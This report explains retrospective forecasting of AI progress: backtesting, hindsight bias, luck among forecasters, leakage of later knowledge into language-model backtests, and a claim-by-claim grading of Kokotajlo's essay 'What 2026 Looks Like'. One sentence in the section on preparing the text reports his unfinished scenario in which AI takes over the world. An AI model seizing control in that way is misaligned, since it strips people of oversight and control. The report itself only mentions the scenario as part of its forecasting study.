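# Retrospective forecasting of AI: which models would have predicted recent developments, and what they imply about the future

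## What is retrospective forecasting?

Retrospective forecasting of artificial intelligence (AI) means comparing what has happened with what people predicted, or with what a given method would have predicted had anyone used it in time, to decide which methods to trust next. Current forecasts differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years, while the median respondent in a large recent survey of AI researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Language models drafted most of that review for RAND, an American research organisation, and RAND staff checked it.

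Retrospective forecasting takes two forms. Grading compares a forecast that a person or group made at the time with the outcome. Backtesting gives a model of AI progress (a stated set of assumptions from which forecasts follow) only the data that existed before some past date, called the information cut-off, and compares its output with what happened later. Grading is impossible for many interesting questions because nobody recorded a forecast. Anyone can run a backtest today, although they will already know the outcome.

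### One test score, two ways of looking back

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., March 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The AI systems tested got between 3.0% and 6.9% of them right. On a sample of 20 problems, with an hour and no calculator, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% right and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

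That August, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of MATH, opened a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Contestants had to predict, among other things, the best score any AI system would reach on MATH by 30 June 2022. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that their combined forecast was 12.7%. The actual best score was 50.3%, which Google researchers reported for their Minerva system on the day of the deadline. Grading the forecast means comparing 12.7% with 50.3% and checking how much probability the forecasters had given to a score that high, which in this case was very little.

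Now suppose that the contest had never taken place. A backtest can still ask what the data of 2021 implied. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested four versions of GPT-2, a language system from the company OpenAI. The versions differ in their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a system that training sets. With 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 billion parameters they scored 5.4%, 6.2%, 6.4% and 6.9%. A straight line through these four points, with size on a logarithmic scale, is roughly

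score (%) = 6.7 + 1.2 × log₁₀(parameters in billions).

On this line, each tenfold increase in parameters adds a little over one percentage point. The line predicts about 10% for Minerva, which has 540 billion parameters. The backtest is therefore about forty points too low, much like the contestants' forecasts. Hendrycks and colleagues drew a similar line in 2021 and concluded that, if the trend held, a system would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which they called impractical.

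The forty points came from further training and from generating many solutions to each problem. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, which was built from PaLM, an existing system with the same 540 billion parameters that scored 8.8% on MATH. Further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages raised the score to 33.6%. Having the system write 64 solutions to each problem, and taking the most common answer, raised it to 50.3%. The line was about right on the effect of size, but it didn't account for these two changes, which mattered more.

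Even that partial success deserves some suspicion. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored only 5.2% in 2021, whereas the line gives 9.4%. Anyone fitting the line today must choose whether to count that result, and whether to account for differences in how researchers trained and prompted each system. A strict backtest would also have to predict the size of the June 2022 record-holder, since nobody in 2021 knew it would have 540 billion parameters. Choices like these can introduce hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once one knows it.

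Professional backtests reduce the room for such choices but don't eliminate it. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to the early data from four measures of AI capability. It recorded how far each curve missed the later points, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the test. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" systems and one for all others, but nobody could have drawn that division before reasoning systems appeared in late 2024.

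### Why the near-term record carries so much weight

Nobody can yet grade a forecast of human-level AI for 2035 or 2047. Sarma and colleagues point out that even people with deep knowledge of AI systems have no track record on this question, because it has never been resolved. We can grade only forecasts of nearer matters, such as test scores, spending and sales, and the record of these is thinner than one might expect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with two other forecasting groups, opens with the complaint that everyone calls AI progress fast, but few state how fast it has been or whether people predicted it.

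A model that predicts when human-level AI will arrive can usually also predict some figures for next year from the same assumptions, such as how much computing power companies will buy or how quickly systems will improve. If those figures turn out badly wrong, at least one assumption is wrong, and the distant date may well depend on it. Accurate figures are weaker evidence, because two models can agree about the next two years and then diverge. For instance, one may assume that AI will come to speed up its own development while the other does not. Until that effect is large enough to measure, even a perfect short-term record cannot show which model is right.

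Sarma and colleagues make the related objection that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. They are right, and this limits what anyone can conclude from the record. The record is still useful, because without it we would have to choose between models by how plausible they sound. How much the result of a checked forecast tells us about an unchecked one depends on whether both forecasts rest on the same assumption.

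### The terms that forecasters use

A benchmark, such as MATH, is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmarks give forecasters a definite number to predict, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that most saturate within years or even months, after which the leading systems all score near the top and their scores no longer clearly distinguish them. The paper therefore places many benchmarks and systems on one common scale. Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a system completes with a stated reliability. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

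Other terms describe what goes into a system. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers spend on training it. A common rule of thumb for language systems is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. Minerva's extra training used 26 billion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 540 billion × 26 billion, or 8 × 10²² operations. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute that a given level of performance requires. Effective compute multiplies the two together: if developers use ten times the compute, and better methods make each operation worth three of the old ones, effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

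The concept is useful but somewhat imprecise. A 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva scored 43.4% on MATH, while a PaLM model nearly nine times its size scored 8.8%. Part of this apparent algorithmic progress came from generating 256 solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. That method uses compute to answer questions after training, so a forecasting model that counts only training compute can't account for it.

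A forecast is usually a spread of probabilities over possible outcomes. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecast of the MATH score for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gave a 10% chance of a score below 55%, a 50% chance of one below 73%, and a 10% chance of one above 90%. The 73% is his median forecast, the value he thought the score was equally likely to fall above or below. (A group's "median" is often the middle one of its members' answers.) The result was at his 41st percentile, which means he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*). That is a good result, but one good result does not establish calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Over many questions, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should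 happen.

Resolution means settling a question by the actual outcome, and it needs rules. For MATH, the answer was the highest score that any eligible system had reached by 30 June. Developers could train the system in any way that did not use the test problems. They did not have to release it, but they had to report the score in a published paper or through an official company channel. Steinhardt would decide unclear cases, which he admitted was a bit sketchy once he was also forecasting.

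Such rules can affect a forecast's score more than the forecast itself does. The best earlier published score on MATH that Lewkowycz and colleagues list is the 6.9% from 2021. Had Google published one day later, the question would probably have resolved near that figure, and the contestants' 12.7% would have been judged too optimistic. Many questions also never resolve cleanly, or have not done so yet. An analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, followed 111 questions about AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

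The hardest forecasts to resolve are those about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems able to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, and list several rival definitions. The choice of wording can shift a forecast by decades. The survey that gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasters may also mean different moments: when a capable system first exists, when companies use it widely, or when its effects show up in wages and output. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts little effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

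### What a good model should have predicted

The newest development to test models against is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 and credited much of the work to Claude, the company's AI system. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, certified it a day later.

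That settles whether the proof is correct, but it is less clear how to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. A forecast question on whether "an AI" would solve the problem could also be hard to resolve when the credit is unclear.

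Spending on AI computing has also grown quickly. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly news digest, reports that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter. That is 103% more than a year earlier, which implies about $57 billion then. Nvidia's sales are largely other companies' spending on computing, so they are better evidence of investment in AI than of what AI users will pay.

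| Date | Development | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Half marks on MATH | Minerva scored 50.3%; the best published score in 2021 was 6.9% |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI released its conversational system, which reached 100 million users within two months, as Sarma and colleagues note |
| Late 2024 | Reasoning models | Developers released systems that work through a problem at length before answering; Epoch AI links them to faster progress on three of four measures |
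| July 2025 | Mathematical Olympiad | AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the leading international contest for school students |
| September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | AI came close to solving the whole of this set of research-level mathematics problems |
| November 2026 | Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge released a proof made with Claude, and Lean's organisations certified it |
| November 2026 | Growth of AI company revenue | Nvidia reported quarterly revenue up 103% in a year, by FORSMILE's account |

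The list leans heavily towards mathematics. Computers can check mathematical answers automatically, which makes the subject easy to train on and to score, and Epoch AI warns that the speed-up it measured may not extend to work that is harder to check. The list also includes only things that happened, so a model that predicted every advance too early would look better on it than it should. The 2021 contest helps offset this because, alongside MATH, it included a test of recognising images altered to fool the system, and progress on that test was somewhat slower than the forecasters expected.

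## How can we tell whether a development was foreseeable?

The developments in the table above are a fair test of a model only if they were foreseeable, which can mean several things. It could mean that someone predicted the development, which we can check in the written record. It could mean that a well-informed person could have predicted it, which depends on what evidence existed and who had access to it. It could mean that a sound model gave it a high probability, which we can check with a backtest. Or it could mean that the development was likely in the first place, which is a question about the world that a single outcome can't settle.

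Contestants in 2021 gave very little probability to a score of 50% on MATH, but a better forecast may have been possible. Someone who expected that score because they thought larger systems alone would achieve it would have been right by luck, since size contributed little to Minerva's score. A sound model can also give a 10% chance to something that then happens.

It is hardest to establish whether an event was likely at all. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 2003 reprint of his 1975 paper, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff considers someone who claims that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or 98.6%. Nobody can prove that person wrong, because the absence of a war refutes only an estimate of 100%. In practice, we have to judge the method that produced the probability by its results over many events.

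### Hindsight bias

Fischhoff's experiments measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. A "Before" group read only the passage. Each of four "After" groups read the same passage plus a sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four groups read a false ending. Fischhoff ran this design six times, using four events.

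In all 24 comparisons, the students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than the Before group did. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. For example, one group that read about Nepal and was told the British had won gave that outcome an average probability of 57%, compared with 34% in the Before group. On average, being told the outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, so something that looks 50% likely in hindsight would have looked about 33% likely beforehand. The effect was larger for outcomes the Before group had thought unlikely, which suggests hindsight could mislead us most about the most surprising AI developments.

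The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for importance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. The increase was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students who knew the ending had to guess the answers of students who did not, and the increase was 8.7 points. This third task closely resembles judging what AI researchers should have expected in 2021, and the students did it badly even with the instructions in front of them.

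Memory is also unreliable. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events on the trips were. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. Roese and Vohs (2012), a review of the field, describes a later experiment in which people made repeated estimates while watching an event unfold. Afterwards, these people correctly remembered how their confidence had grown, but thought it had grown earlier than it did. Someone who became convinced in 2023 that language models would transform the economy may sincerely remember thinking so in 2021.

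Hindsight bias is moderate in size and doesn't appear everywhere. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. FORRT's public list of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, includes one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable once they knew them, although their memories of what they had expected still shifted towards what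 happened. No single correction for hindsight bias would therefore work for everyone.

Attempts to reduce hindsight bias have had mixed results. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Roese and Vohs favour asking people to explain how other outcomes could have come about. In one study, physicians who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis still showed some bias, but less than those who did not. Asking for two or three alternatives works best. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants who had to list twelve ways an election or a football game could have gone differently were more biased than those who listed four, because they found the task hard and took this as a sign that few alternatives existed.

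Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Both findings can be right if considering alternatives works and most other methods don't. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found some further evidence that the bias can be reduced. Participants who had already judged an event in hindsight gave lower probabilities when asked to judge it again as if they didn't know the outcome. But the effect of these exercises is uncertain, so it's better to ask people who don't know the outcome, as Fischhoff did with his Before groups.

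### Luck among many forecasters

A written forecast from before the event removes the problem of memory but leaves the problem of luck. Suppose that 1,000 people publish forecasts, that none has any skill, and that each has a 1% chance of matching the outcome. The expected number who match it is

1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

Suppose 1,000 people independently make forecasts, each with a 1% chance of matching a later event by luck. The chance that at least one forecast matches is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Someone who later searches for people who predicted the event will find about ten, and all of them may have persuasive explanations of how they did it.

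Now suppose that five of the 1,000 are skilled and each has a 50% chance of being right. We should expect 2.5 skilled people and about 10 lucky ones to be right, so only about 20% of those who are right are skilled. If those who were right then forecast a second, equally hard question, we should expect 1.25 skilled people and 0.1 lucky ones to be right again, so about 93% of those who are right twice are skilled. A second test therefore distinguishes skill from luck far better than further study of the first success.

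Given this calculation, researchers looking for good forecasters should choose whom to study before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking everyone who entered a certain contest. They should count failed forecasts as well as successful ones, including any that the forecasters no longer mention, and then test the apparent winners on new questions. It also helps to decide beforehand what counts as a match. A vague prediction might have a 20% chance of seeming right, in which case about 200 of 1,000 unskilled people would appear to have foreseen the outcome.

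Unlike the two tests so far, real questions are often not independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a contest held in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over both possible results of the presidential election. Someone who wanted to win the contest would do better to assume one result and answer every question accordingly, because this gives about an even chance of an excellent score. The winner of one 2022 contest admitted to choosing answers that maximised the chance of winning.

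Someone who assumed in 2021 that language models would keep improving quickly could have been right about investment, test scores and chatbots. Because those successes partly rest on the same assumption, ten of them may be little more evidence of forecasting skill than one. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single surprise decides every result.

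### Reconstructing what was knowable

To test whether a well-informed person could have predicted a development, we need to choose a cut-off date, collect the papers, data and forecasts that were public by then, and give them to someone who doesn't know what happened. That person should assign probabilities to several possible outcomes, including ones that did not occur. For the MATH contest, a cut-off in August 2021 would include the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues and exclude everything about Minerva.

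The person collecting the evidence usually knows the outcome, which can bias what they select. Fischhoff's students considered different facts important depending on how they thought the story ended. Someone compiling a file on MATH today would naturally look for early papers on the methods that Minerva used, but a 2021 reader would have met those ideas among hundreds of others that led nowhere. It's safer to follow a fixed rule, such as collecting every paper from certain conferences. Old figures also need checking against their original versions. Paleka and colleagues mention that the energy company Enron revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer report the original numbers.

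Forecasting exercises on past questions, sometimes called pastcasting, rest on the assumption that people treat an unknown past much as they treat the future. Fischhoff reports some support for this from five other experiments, in which changing when the possible outcomes were set did not affect how likely people thought they were.

Asking people who don't know an outcome to predict it works well for obscure results, such as the score on a minor benchmark. It works badly for the developments that people most want to explain, because almost everyone who can follow a machine-learning paper from 2021 has heard of ChatGPT. Language models may offer a way around this, since their training data end at a certain date.

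### How later information leaks into the test

The cleanest method is to ask a language model only about events after its training ended. This leaves a short and recent period, however, and none of the developments of 2022 can fall within it for a current system. The obvious shortcut is to tell the system to ignore everything after some earlier date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine systems and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. They used the Brier score,

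Brier score = (p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

The systems scored much better on events from the period covered by their training data than on later ones, and telling them to ignore what they knew closed only 48% of the gap. Later events might have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues also compared two systems on the same questions from late 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data end in September 2024, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data run to about the end of that year, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that neither system could know about. This is only one pair of systems, but it makes knowledge of the outcomes a much more likely explanation for the gap than difficulty.

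Reading a system's explanation doesn't reveal whether it used knowledge of later events. When Li and colleagues asked for written reasoning, over 98% of it contained no reference to later events, yet the advantage remained. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a stricter check that dates each claim in the reasoning and makes the system redo its forecast using only the claims that pass. This should remove leaks that appear in the text, but the system may still base its probability on knowledge it never writes down.

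Web searches can also return information from after the cutoff date, even with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on 393 questions with Google's date filter set to exclude anything after each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One page was a missile database that first appeared in 2017, but its editors kept adding launches until 2023. Another was an old article with a current headline in its sidebar.

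They then gave a language model different sets of these pages for 93 questions. It scored 0.242 (lower is better) with pages free of later information, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the leakiest pages. A backtest using the ordinary date filter could therefore make a system barely better than a coin toss look like an excellent forecaster. About 46% of pages contained later information when the cut-off was in 2021 or 2022, the years that matter most for explaining the rise of language models, compared with 27% when it was in 2025.

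Search results can reveal later events even when every page is correctly dated, because today's search engine ranks the pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The wording of a question can also give away the answer. Suppose a forecaster today is asked to answer as if it were 2021 whether AI will reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad before 2040. A forecaster who knows that the question has already been resolved can infer that the answer is yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2040. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time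 of the test.

A fixed archive of old web pages avoids some of these leaks, and filtering removes others. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 137 of 10,000 audited search results (1.37%) still stated a later fact after passing its filter. If leaks were independent, a forecaster who read 50 such pages would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one, although many of the leaked facts would be irrelevant to the question.

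*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes to measure the remaining leakage and correct for it. The method compares a system's errors on events before and after its training cut-off, adjusting for the difficulty of each question with a measure such as human forecasts made at the time. This gives an estimate, with a margin of error, of how much the backtest overstates the system's accuracy.

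### Language models that have read only old text

A system trained only on text from before a cut-off date does not have to ignore later knowledge, because it has none. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish, lists several families of such systems. The most useful for studying AI are TiMaGPT, twelve models with cut-offs between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT, with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. Others have much earlier cut-offs, some before the First World War. Developers have to train these systems from scratch, because a modern model given extra training on old text has no real cut-off, as *Lüshi-1840* (2026) points out.

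Researchers still have to check that the training data contains no text from after the cut-off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A model with a 1913 cut-off should recall many of the earlier events and none of the later ones. The test includes earlier events because a model that knows nothing would also fail to recall later ones.

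The main drawback is that these systems are weak. The TiMaGPT models are only the size of the smallest GPT-2, so they can't be expected to reason well about a research paper. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), versions of Talkie-1930, a much larger 13-billion-parameter model trained on old text, scored between 20 and 23, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. If a 2021 model failed to predict ChatGPT, it might simply have been a poor forecaster. But if it repeatedly gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to plausible alternatives, that would be good evidence that the developments were foreseeable.

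### Was "What 2026 Looks Like" an ordinary expectation?

In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay imagining the following years of AI, which many readers now find remarkably accurate. Thane (2025) wrote on an internet forum that they could not have come close to its predictions in 2021. But *AI 2027*, a newer scenario by Kokotajlo and others, seemed quite ordinary to them, and they wondered whether this was only because they had since learned about the field. If so, a reader who was fully informed in 2021 might have found the earlier essay just as ordinary.

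Kokotajlo thought this was about two-thirds of the explanation, and that the other third was that *AI 2027* is more cautious. He recalled people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him in 2021 that the essay "seems about right to me". He thought the best way to make unusually good predictions is to focus on the right things before others do and then extrapolate in fairly basic ways.

If he is right, hardly anyone predicted these developments, but a well-informed person could have. That seems plausible, but the evidence is thin. It is his memory, four years later, of friendly remarks about his own work, and people who thought the essay was wrong may have kept quiet. Employees of AI companies may also have known about unpublished results, so their reaction is weak evidence of what a member of the public could have worked out. And "about right" could mean only that they found the story plausible,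 not that they thought its particular claims were probable.

Written comments and forecasts from 2021 would be better evidence. Someone could also turn Thane's question into an experiment by splitting the essay into separate claims, mixing them with equally detailed alternatives, and asking a language model with a 2021 cut-off how likely each one is. The model's training data would have to end before the essay appeared, or the model might repeat what Kokotajlo wrote.

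## How are old forecasts found and graded?

Kokotajlo's essay is a good text to learn grading on, because it is detailed, old enough to check, and the subject of several gradings that don't fully agree. Much of the result depends on choices a grader makes before looking up a single outcome. A careful grader would:

1. find the earliest dated version of the forecast;
2. check whether the author changed it later;
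3. split the prose into single claims;
4. decide what would make each claim right or wrong before looking up the outcomes;
5. mark the claims that were already true, or nearly certain, when the author wrote them;
6. have more than one person grade the list independently;
7. publish every claim with its verdict.

### Preparing the text

Kokotajlo (2021), *What 2026 looks like*, is dated 6 August 2021 on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, his employer at the time. A copy of the introduction appeared on a second forum the next day as kokotajlod (2021), *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. The words in brackets, which he later dropped, could lead a grader to treat every detail as his central estimate, but he warned in the introduction that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from the story.

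The current text of *What 2026 looks like* contains additions that Kokotajlo marked as edits. In one, from the day after he published, he noted that chatbots in China already earned $420 million a year and had 10 million active users, and he predicted that the world market would grow faster than the 30% a year that others expected. A grader can date that forecast separately. To find any unmarked changes, a grader would have to compare the current text with an archived page from August 2021, because the copy on the second forum lacks the yearly predictions.

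Authors also add context after publishing a forecast. After ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo wrote in a comment that in 2021 his median date for advanced AI had been about 2029, and that AI takes over the world in his unfinished chapter on 2027. This helps explain what he believed, but he hadn't published it in 2021, so it can't count for or against his 2021 essay.

Splitting prose into claims takes judgement. Kokotajlo wrote that the biggest systems of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use a significant share of Nvidia's chips. A grader can count this as four claims, or as one that fails if any part is wrong. A grader who lists only explicit predictions would also miss those that are implied. In a passage on propaganda, Kokotajlo mentions "the lead-up to Harris' election", wrongly implying that Kamala Harris would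 win the presidency in 2024.

Each claim then needs a criterion for judging whether it came true. Kokotajlo's claim about 2022 that "The hype is building" has none. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, gives each of its predictions an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the wording is never edited afterwards. The grader of an essay has to supply the criteria, and can easily choose ones that fit the result. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of verdicts, rates this "False in the relevant sense", on the ground that counting lines of code is not a relevant measure. That may well be right, but a grader who had settled on lines of code in advance might have reached a different verdict.

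Graders should also mark what was already true when a forecast was made, as Kokotajlo's note about China shows. He predicted that people in 2022 would pay for chatbots because they were fun to talk to, but millions were already using them in 2021. His claim that AI would have no detectable effect on economic growth by 2024 was probably not in much doubt either. Both deserve less credit than a claim that most people would have rejected.

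The State of AI Report also shows the value of publishing the whole list. It graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if they count as half and 67% if they count as hits. Five of the ten forecasts from 2025 were partial hits, and no earlier year had more than two. The authors advise readers to be suspicious of partial hits. They also say that their misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018, for instance, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

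### The 2025 scorecard

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades Kokotajlo's claims about 2022, 2023 and 2024. These are the results, with the totals recounted:

| Year | Right | Unclear or partly right | Wrong | Claims | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

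The grader's own bottom row gave 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33, next to a total of 35. A commenter noticed that the 8 and the 6 should be 9 and 7, but then concluded that there must be 37 claims. That is also wrong, since 19 + 9 + 7 = 35. The slip probably has a simple cause. The grader had first found 33 claims, and a language model then found two more about 2022. If the grader added these to the row for 2022 and forgot to update the bottom row, the result would be exactly this error. The published average score is also off. On a scale where a right claim earns 2 points and an unclear one earns 1, the table gives

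(19 × 2 + 9 × 1) / 35 = 1.34,

whereas the post gives 1.43, perhaps with two digits swapped. None of this changes the overall picture, but nobody could have found the errors if the grader had published only a summary.

The share of correct claims falls from 78% to 44% as the essay's predictions extend further ahead. That is still a good result for a story whose author expected it to go wrong quickly. But one person graded the claims, in about an hour and mostly by intuition. The grader changed several verdicts after showing them to the forecaster Eli Lifland, who did not check them all carefully and was working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*.

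Other readers disagreed with some of the verdicts. Kokotajlo had predicted that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 and that the number of chatbot users would grow more slowly. The grader considered this one of his worst predictions, while a commenter thought it was completely right. Kokotajlo also predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The grader thought this was among the most impressive predictions, but had compared it with a system that used 3.5 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as much. A commenter suggested xAI's Grok-2 instead, at 3 × 10²⁵. That is much closer, but one example can't confirm a claim about the largest run of all.

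The scorecard also rates each claim's difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something with no trend to go on. The grader multiplies this by the score for correctness to get what he calls "smartness". Kokotajlo averaged 3.37, compared with 2.50 for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov in an earlier study, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. The formula favours bold claims. An unclear result on the hardest claims earns 5 points (1 × 5), while being right about something experts already agreed on earns 4 (2 × 2). A wrong claim earns zero points whether it was cautious or reckless.

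### Could a language model do the grading?

The grader also gave the essay to o3-mini, a small reasoning system from OpenAI, which was fairly good at finding claims. It listed 29, and the grader accepted 23 of them, including the two that the grader had missed. But it also merged separate claims, overlooked others, and changed the date of a claim about China from 2024 to 2030.

Its verdicts were much worse. They covered only 2022 and 2023, because its training data ended in October 2023 and it couldn't search the web. On the scale from 0 to 2, its scores differed from the grader's by 0.75 on average. The table above shows how poor that is. For those two years the grader marked 12 claims right, 5 unclear and 2 wrong. Giving every claim a 2 without reading it would produce an average difference of

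(12 × 0 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 19 = 0.47.

o3-mini even gave a verdict on a prediction about 2030, with a plausible explanation. The grader found its reasons generally convincing and thought that it mostly lacked facts it could have looked up. Later systems can search the web, and graders of Aschenbrenner's essay, discussed below, have relied on one heavily.

### What Kokotajlo got right and wrong

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through Kokotajlo's essay with him for the magazine *Asterisk*. Kokotajlo's clearest success was on chatbots. He predicted rising excitement about them, training costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and enough revenue in 2023 to recover those costs within about a year. If anything, he was too cautious about their use. He expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 and now puts the number in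 the billions.

He also foresaw that AI systems would write out their reasoning before answering. In his story, systems write "notes-to-self" in 2024, without much success, and in 2025 developers focus more on having systems run longer before they answer than on making them bigger. This closely resembles the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024. But he expected the extra work to happen in "bureaucracies", programs in which several AI components pass work to one another. That describes today's agent frameworks better than it describes a single system reasoning at length, so a strict grader might call the claim partly right.

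He predicted the general direction more reliably than the dates. He placed a contest over chips between America and China, with export controls, in 2024, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the controls came in late 2022. The same post, whose author had helped write *AI 2027*, opens its assessment with "He got it all right" and then lists exceptions. A claim-by-claim count found that closer to half of his claims were right, although it doesn't account for how surprising many of the correct ones were.

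Kokotajlo's largest error was about propaganda. In his essay, he predicted that by 2026 political groups would be using AI to censor and persuade people so effectively that the internet would have split into separate territories, one with its own email and payment systems. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but that he remained very uncertain about how much AI influences opinion, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. We can be confident that the internet didn't split as he described, but much less confident that AI propaganda has had little effect.

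Kokotajlo also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. Collier notes that most of them were late and that the shortage grew worse, especially for the fast memory that AI chips need. Kokotajlo accepts that he overestimated how quickly companies could build factories. He doesn't accept that he overestimates change in the physical world generally, since he had predicted that self-driving cars would not arrive soon.

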